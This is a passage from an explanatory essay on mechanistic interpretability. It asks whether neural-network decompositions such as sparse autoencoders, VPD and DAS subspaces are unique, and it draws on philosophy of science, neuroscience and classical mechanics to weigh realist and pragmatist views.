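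Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights excludes some substitutes that compute a different function. The advantage shows in a comparison between VPD, which imposes this requirement, and transcoders, which are sparse models trained to imitate a network's MLP components. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the final output, the transcoders learned to work only with the kind of input they had seen in training. Those trained on the original model's activations raised its prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when they received those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions.

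But the same weights can be split into pieces in many ways. For example, a layer that copies its two inputs can be split into one piece that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, or into one piece for each diagonal direction, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and only the requirement to use few pieces on each input can distinguish them. On the input (1, 0), the first decomposition needs one piece and the second needs two. If every input has two nonzero coordinates and lies on neither diagonal, both decompositions always need two pieces, and the requirement no longer distinguishes them.

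The demand about removal is causal, and it covers any combination of the unneeded pieces, not only all of them at once. Two pieces may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both is harmless but removing one is not. VPD should count both as needed. During training, it searches for the most damaging combinations of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran such searches on the finished decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, though not a completely robust one, because a strong enough search can exploit faint interference that is irrelevant in practice.

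Decompositions trained from different seeds still contain different directions. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a direction in one decomposition and its closest match in another.

| Method | What training preserves | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, directions that pieces read | Output | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that pieces write | Output | 0.48 |
| Transcoders for single layers | Output | 0.44 |
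| Transcoders for single layers | Each MLP's own output | 0.81 |

Across seeds, VPD's pieces are far more similar after training than before, when their similarity was about 0.13, but less similar than the features of ordinary transcoders. As with SAEs, methods that target the final output give less similar results across seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be "an entire space" of optimal decompositions that are all faithful to the mechanism, and they value faithfulness above agreement between seeds.

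Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise complexity when they group pieces into larger components. They minimise the number of bits needed to name the active components, plus α times the size of those components. With 10,000 equally common components, two simple ones merge at α = 1 if each is needed in more than about 13 per cent of the cases where the other is. At α = 10, the threshold is about 60 per cent. They did not tune α carefully, and say that no principled general measure of a component's computational simplicity exists.

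### Penalising the weights of a dictionary

A simpler change is to penalise large weights in the SAE itself. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, adding the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the training objective. They counted shared features using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

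Across three seeds, the penalty raised the share of live features that matched from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But it also eliminated most of the dictionary. In the setting used for steering, one regularised SAE had 1,699 live features, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600.

Jedryszek and Crook also sampled 300 live features from each kind of SAE and used each feature to steer the model on three prompts. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the concept in the feature's automatic description. The success rate was 6.3 per cent for unregularised features and 13.0 per cent for regularised ones, but the second figure leaves out 115 regularised features that had no valid description. Every unregularised feature had one. Counting the 115 as failures would lower the regularised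 rate to 8.0 per cent.

They suspect, but didn't test, that much of the benefit comes from choosing a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn something similar. This fits Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that smaller dictionaries share more of their features. The penalty isn't causal, because its strength doesn't depend on what the features do in the network. It makes training more repeatable, but training could still reach the same arbitrary choice each time.

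### Constraints from linguistics

Theories of the task could also limit the choice. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the set of possible alignment maps is still essentially unconstrained, and proposes using linguistics to set explicit, falsifiable limits. Its case studies come from phonology (sound systems) and morphology (word structure).

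The map that joined a subject's gender to the number of its verb shows how such a limit might work. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so English grammar gives a reason to reject the map. This reason depends on the language, since past-tense Russian verbs also agree in gender. A linguistic constraint can therefore exclude some parasite features that pass every intervention test. It helps less where there is no established theory, and it doesn't determine the axes for a variable that spans several dimensions.

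It could also exclude the right answer, because a language model needn't divide language as linguists do, and linguists disagree with one another. Formal semantics distinguishes beliefs, hypothetical situations and pictures, because different inferences follow from each. In Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces, one operation produces them all. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared the two views in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace that controls whether a model reports an object's real colour or its hypothetical one. The same subspace also worked for beliefs, pictures and past events.

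The average transfer in three models was between 0.71 and 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the control achieved on the original kind of context. Steele and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use a shared format, but they don't claim to settle the semantics of English. Requiring each kind of context to have its own subspace would have excluded this result in advance. Linguistic theory seems safer as a source of hypotheses to test than as a fixed limit on the maps.

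### Stricter batteries of tests

Researchers can also narrow the choice by making the causal tests harder, as Steele and colleagues did by combining several controls. Their prompts gave an object, such as a cup, one colour in reality and another in a painting, and then mentioned the object again. They swapped part of the activation to make the model report the other colour. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along a random direction succeeded in 58.3 per cent of cases, as did swapping along the average difference between the two contexts. DAS, which learns the subspace to swap, succeeded in 88.3 per cent with one dimension and 100 per cent with four, but only the improvement over the random result is evidence for the learned subspace.

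They also looked for a double dissociation, in which one intervention affects behaviour A but not B, and another affects B but not A. The model had to apply a rule that gave blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben.

| Subspace trained to change | Colour report changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| The colour report | 100% | 0% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% |

The result rules out the hypothesis that a single subspace controls both answers. It was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for colour also changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases. The test was uninformative for Pythia-2.8B because that model couldn't apply the rule.

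Both controls are causal, but neither rules out every false fit. A random subspace is untrained, so it is easier to beat than a subspace trained on an arbitrary rule. DAS also learned the two subspaces from different outputs, so the dissociation could arise if the model had only one colour variable and DAS joined it to two different output directions. A control with arbitrary pairings, like the one that made a carry change a sum by 3 or 7, would test this.

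Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) focus on the measure itself in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten systems with known explanations, from a simulated gas to a classic computer processor, and made broken versions of each explanation. They checked which of more than thirty measures distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones. Unlike IIA, their own measure, the causal abstraction error, changes several variables at once, can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and includes a faithfulness test. This test disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out and counts any effect on the explained variables as an error.

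In six small experiments with subtle faults, IIA detected two of the faults and the new measure detected all six. Without the faithfulness test, the new measure missed two. Changing several variables at once also addresses a weakness in the earlier search of small networks, where two neurons each passed as the location of "or" although the two mappings couldn't both be right.

An explanation can fail the faithfulness test even if it is accurate for every input. In the three-unit network whose output is 2h₂ + h₃, h₂ is zero for every input. An explanation in which the signal travels through h₃, with h₂ left out, would fail because disturbing h₂ changes the output. Whether it should fail depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover states the network never reaches. Méloux and colleagues saw a similar effect in one experiment, where disturbing the omitted parts sometimes made a valid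 explanation look worse.

They also acknowledge that a complicated enough map could still pass all their tests. Their systems came with hand-built maps, so the experiments show that the measure can detect a bad explanation when the map is reasonable, but not that a search guided by the measure would find a reasonable map.

The assumptions remove different kinds of freedom, so combining them can help, but each leaves a choice open:

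| Assumption | Freedom removed | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | Mixing of units | Which neurons and which algorithm |
| Rotations only | Nonlinear maps, stretching and shearing | Axes inside each variable's subspace; some joined directions |
| Linear maps only | Nonlinear lookup tables | Axes inside each subspace; parasite features |
| Penalty on map complexity | Maps that cost more than their accuracy is worth | The measure of complexity and its price |
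| Success on different inputs | Maps that memorise their examples | Maps that agree on every input tested; joined regularities |
| Interventions on single hidden factors | All mixing of the factors | Order and scale; in a network, what counts as an intervention |
| Sparse activations | Rotation, where few features are active at once | Order and scale; directions in crowded subspaces |
| Sparse connections | Most bases of an effective subspace | Ties between equally sparse bases |
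| Decomposition of weights | Substitutes whose parts don't add up to the network's weights | Different ways to split the same weights |
| Penalty on SAE weights | Most of the dictionary | Differences between seeds in about two thirds of the surviving features |
| Linguistic theory | Maps that join variables the theory separates | The choice of theory; axes inside each subspace |
| Interventions on several variables | Explanations that work only for one variable at a time | Axes inside each subspace; complicated maps |
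| Faithfulness tests | Explanations that omit parts with an effect | Complicated maps; which unusual states should count |
| Random-subspace controls and double dissociations | Effects that any subspace would have; one subspace for both behaviours | Axes inside each subspace; joined directions |

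## Whether one decomposition is needed

Several decompositions may pass the same causal tests. Whether this matters depends on what a decomposition is for, and there are three main views. Realists hold that a network uses one set of features, so if several candidates pass, the tests are too weak. Pragmatists hold that a decomposition is good if it helps people predict and control the network's behaviour, so several may be good. Others treat only what all the passing decompositions share, such as a subspace or a partition of states, as the finding, and regard the remaining differences as notation.

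### Realism and the case for better tests

Interpretability researchers often use realist language. Williams and colleagues quote one review's reference to "the true, disentangled features" and another's to "carving neural networks at their joints". They object that such phrases assume a network has one natural decomposition, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. For example, feature splitting looks like a failure only if there is a correct level of detail to find. Méloux and colleagues add that people prefer a single explanation partly for psychological reasons, such as a wish for a definite answer, but this preference isn't evidence that a network has only one explanation.

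The realist can reply that rival explanations often look equally good only because the tests so far have been weak. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence doesn't settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know they didn't buy six oranges, but we don't know which of several possible combinations they did buy. This underdetermination is transient, because looking in the bag would settle the question. It would be permanent if no possible evidence could settle it.

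The realist is right about the transient cases. In the small xor network, two neurons each passed as the location of "or" only because the test changed one variable at a time. But researchers have also constructed many rivals, both by theorem and by enumeration, so the realist cannot rely on the view, held by many philosophers of science, that we should not doubt a good theory until someone produces a serious rival.

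Other cases look permanent. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. A natural response is to drop any claim about this velocity, since the theory implies that there can be no evidence for it. The axes inside a subspace have the same status if the only evidence comes from swapping the whole subspace. A realist who thinks one set of axes is correct needs other evidence, such as different predictions for different parts of the subspace.

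### A choice that another experiment settles

It isn't always obvious which kind of case a researcher is facing. Suppose a network should answer "true" if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Its hidden layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, which copy the inputs. Two decompositions of this layer are:

- *Total*: the whole layer carries one variable, h₁ + h₂, and the answer is "true" if this total is above 0.75.
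- *Separate*: each unit carries its own variable, and the answer is "true" if either is above 0.75.

Swapping one unit or both between two runs always produces one of the activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both decompositions predict the right answer for all four, so both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, no matter how many swaps are run.

Now suppose the experimenter sets both units to their average value, 0.5, as in one common form of ablation. The total is 1, so the first decomposition predicts "true". Neither unit is above 0.75, so the second predicts "false". The result depends on the next layer, which could compute either of these outputs and answer "true" if the number is above zero:

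Network A: h₁ + h₂ − 0.75

Network B: ReLU(h₁ − 0.75) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.75)

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.75, false | 0, false |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.25, true | 0.25, true |
| (1, 1) | 1.25, true | 0.50, true |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25, true | 0, false |
| (0.7, 0) | −0.05, false | 0, false |

The experiment therefore supports *total* in network A and *separate* in network B. The choice between them is empirical, although it looked like a matter of notation.

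No single cutoff makes *separate* fit network A's results. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would account for the result at (0.5, 0.5), which requires a cutoff below 0.5, but network A also answers "false" at (0.7, 0), which requires a cutoff of at least 0.7. The second result is needed because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, a prediction always depends on a group of assumptions, so its failure shows that at least one of them is false but not which one.

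Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two theories that share all their observable consequences today may not share them later, since new instruments and background knowledge change what people can observe. This applies to the two decompositions, because they were equivalent only relative to swaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the common reply that the problem remains if every theory always has some rival, even if the rival changes.

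No input to either network produces (0.5, 0.5), so someone who cares only about ordinary inputs could reasonably ignore the difference. It does matter to anyone who plans to steer the network.

### Pragmatism and badly chosen variables

Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. They compare networks with living things, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing may be a single step in one explanation, while another explains how the opening and closing of ion channels produces the firing. Neither level is more real than the other. A coarse feature and the finer features it splits into may be related in a similar way.

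This kind of pluralism doesn't cover the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because those explain the same behaviour at the same level. A pragmatist can accept them as equally useful, but can't say that they answer different questions.

A pragmatist also has to say what the decomposition is for. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal resolves the dispute over "interpretability illusions", since one side wanted a faithful account of the mechanism and the other could settle for prediction and control. But a decomposition that works for control may not work for other kinds of prediction. For example, someone who used the coordinate that joined gender to verb number to predict ordinary text would wrongly expect a plural verb after "the woman". Once the goal is fixed, how well a decomposition serves it is an objective fact about the network.

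Some variables are poor choices even though they carry all the information. Nelson Goodman's example is "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "green" and "grue", but the two words lead to different expectations about later emeralds. *Green and grue causal variables* raises the same puzzle for causal models, using variables that can be translated into each other. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* gives a practical example from brain imaging, where researchers group thousands of tiny measured regions into larger ones, and a bad grouping may mix regions with different functions. Spirtes also examines how replacing a set of variables with an equivalent one makes causal inference harder. A pragmatist can therefore reject a contrived set of variables without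 claiming that there is one correct set.

The effect of changing a total can depend on which of its parts change, as with total cholesterol. Suppose a patient has 50 units of HDL and 100 of LDL, and a risk score equals LDL minus HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 30 units adds 30 to the score if the increase is all LDL, adds 10 if the ratio of LDL to HDL stays the same, and subtracts 30 if the increase is all HDL. "Raise total cholesterol by 30" therefore has no definite effect on the score, though it would if HDL and LDL had the same effect. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well-defined just when the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it.

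The instruction "raise x₁" had the same defect in the four-state example. The forum post *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* raises a similar problem about the claim that an attention head makes a model truthful. It is unclear what intervention this claim refers to, or where "truthfulness" begins and ends. The post's title overstates the problem, though. Researchers have to choose which actions count as an intervention, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, but they don't choose the results.

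### The same dispute about the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty with memory engrams, the lasting changes in the brain that store something learned and allow later recall. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* describes molecules, synapses (the connections between neurons) and groups of neurons as candidates for the physical vehicle of a memory.

Mace separates the problem of where a vehicle's boundaries lie from the problem of which of several candidates is the real vehicle. The first is difficult because adding a neuron to a proposed group could give either a better approximation of the same vehicle or a different vehicle. The second arises because an experiment that activates a group of neurons also changes their synapses and molecules.

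Mace lists working criteria neuroscientists use to match a pattern of brain activity to a mental state. The pattern should occur when the mental state does, blocking it should reduce the relevant behaviour, recreating it should produce the behaviour, and the proposed match should fit the other data. Blocking and recreating a pattern are close to ablation and steering, and many directions in a neural network can pass those tests.

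Mace attributes part of the problem to imprecise tools, because experimenters can't change one part of a brain while holding the rest fixed. In an artificial network, they can set any activation without changing the others, yet rival decompositions remain. Better tools might therefore rule out many candidates for the engram and still leave more than one.

Both fields also need a standard for recognising the same vehicle again. To show that something reliably stores a memory, researchers must find it in other brains and with other methods, so they must know what would count as finding it. Similarly, the number of features that two sparse autoencoders share depends on the rule for matching features. A coarser description, such as the percentage of active neurons in a region, is easier to match but rules out fewer candidates. Mace regards these problems as limits on what we can know and thinks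 they favour pragmatism. A realist could accept the limits and still think that there is a fact to discover.

### What equivalent descriptions share

Physicists usually treat the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics as equivalent descriptions. The Lagrangian formulation gives a system's state as positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian as positions and momenta. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that the two are not equivalent, because their spaces of possible states have different structures. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala report that she favours the Hamiltonian version because it needs less structure. Erik Curiel favours the Lagrangian one because it isolates constraints that every classical system must satisfy.

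Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, shows that the answer depends on what each theory includes and on the standard of equivalence. One of his examples uses two Lagrangians for a particle moving along a line with velocity v:

L₁ = v² and L₂ = 2v²

The Lagrangians v² and 2v² both imply that the particle keeps a constant velocity, so they allow the same motions. The momentum p is the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to v, which is 2v for the first and 4v for the second, and the corresponding Hamiltonians are p²/4 and p²/8. A particle with a momentum of 4 has a velocity of 2 under the first Hamiltonian and 1 under the second. If only the equations of motion in each theory's own variables matter, the usual translation is not an equivalence, because the two Lagrangians count as the same while their Hamiltonians count as different. If the Lagrangians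 and Hamiltonians themselves also matter, the translation is an equivalence for a large class of systems.

Barrett concludes that a theory's real content is whatever stays the same under the chosen standard of equivalence. This supports the third view of features, but it also requires researchers to choose and defend a standard first. A standard that takes the mathematics at face value is too strict, because it treats two versions of general relativity that differ only in a sign convention as rival theories. In a network, the same mistake would make swapping a variable's 0s and 1s look like a new finding. A standard is too loose if it lets any consistent theory count as true of the world, because all consistent theories are then equivalent. Similarly, if the alignment map is unrestricted, almost every algorithm for the same task fits the network.

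When the decompositions that pass are closely related, what they share is informative. If they differ only by a rotation inside a subspace, they share the subspace, which researchers can test, compare across inputs and intervene on. But the three pairs of variables for the four states share only the partition into four states, which leaves open whether x₁ xor x₂ is a feature. The shared part can also shrink if someone finds another decomposition that passes, or grow if another test eliminates one, as the test at (0.5, 0.5) did.

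### Which uses need a unique answer

Steering requires only one direction that produces the desired change. Adding a particular vector to an activation is the same operation whichever variables a researcher prefers, so it is compatible with all three views. If ten different vectors produce the same change without side effects, any of them will do. Realists caution only that successful steering doesn't identify the model's own feature.

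Monitoring requires more than knowing how vectors steer, because vectors that steer identically can give different readings of the same activation. But a pragmatist can still choose between monitors by comparing their errors on examples with known answers. A researcher can also rule out an algorithm without a unique decomposition, but only if every alignment map they are willing to accept fails.

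Claims that a feature is missing depend more on the choice of decomposition. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. One dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and another could have nine, one for each coloured shape. Both rebuild every activation exactly, and removing an active entry from either can change the output. But the six-entry dictionary has no feature for red squares, and the nine-entry dictionary has no feature for red. The six-entry dictionary is better if we prefer fewer entries in total. If we prefer fewer active entries, the nine-entry dictionary is better because it represents each coloured shape with one entry instead of two.

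"The network has no feature for red squares" is therefore a claim about one decomposition unless the researcher can restate it in terms that all decompositions share. Some claims of absence can be restated this way. If a layer gives the input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activation, no decomposition of that layer can recover the value of the first input. Likewise, if changing some property never moves an activation from one equivalence class to another, the later layers don't use that property under any choice of variables.

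A complete list of features depends even more on the decomposition. Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. To do this, a realist must find the one correct list. A pragmatist can offer only a list adequate for a stated purpose. Someone who accepts only what all decompositions share may have to list subspaces or classes of states instead of named features.

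Even a unique list of features might leave out some of a network's knowledge or goals. Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge or a goal without any internal part that stands for it. For example, a chess program may choose a move by searching through thousands of possible continuations, without any single variable that contains its reason for preferring that move. A safety check that looked only for a variable representing a dangerous goal could miss a goal that the system pursues without such a variable.
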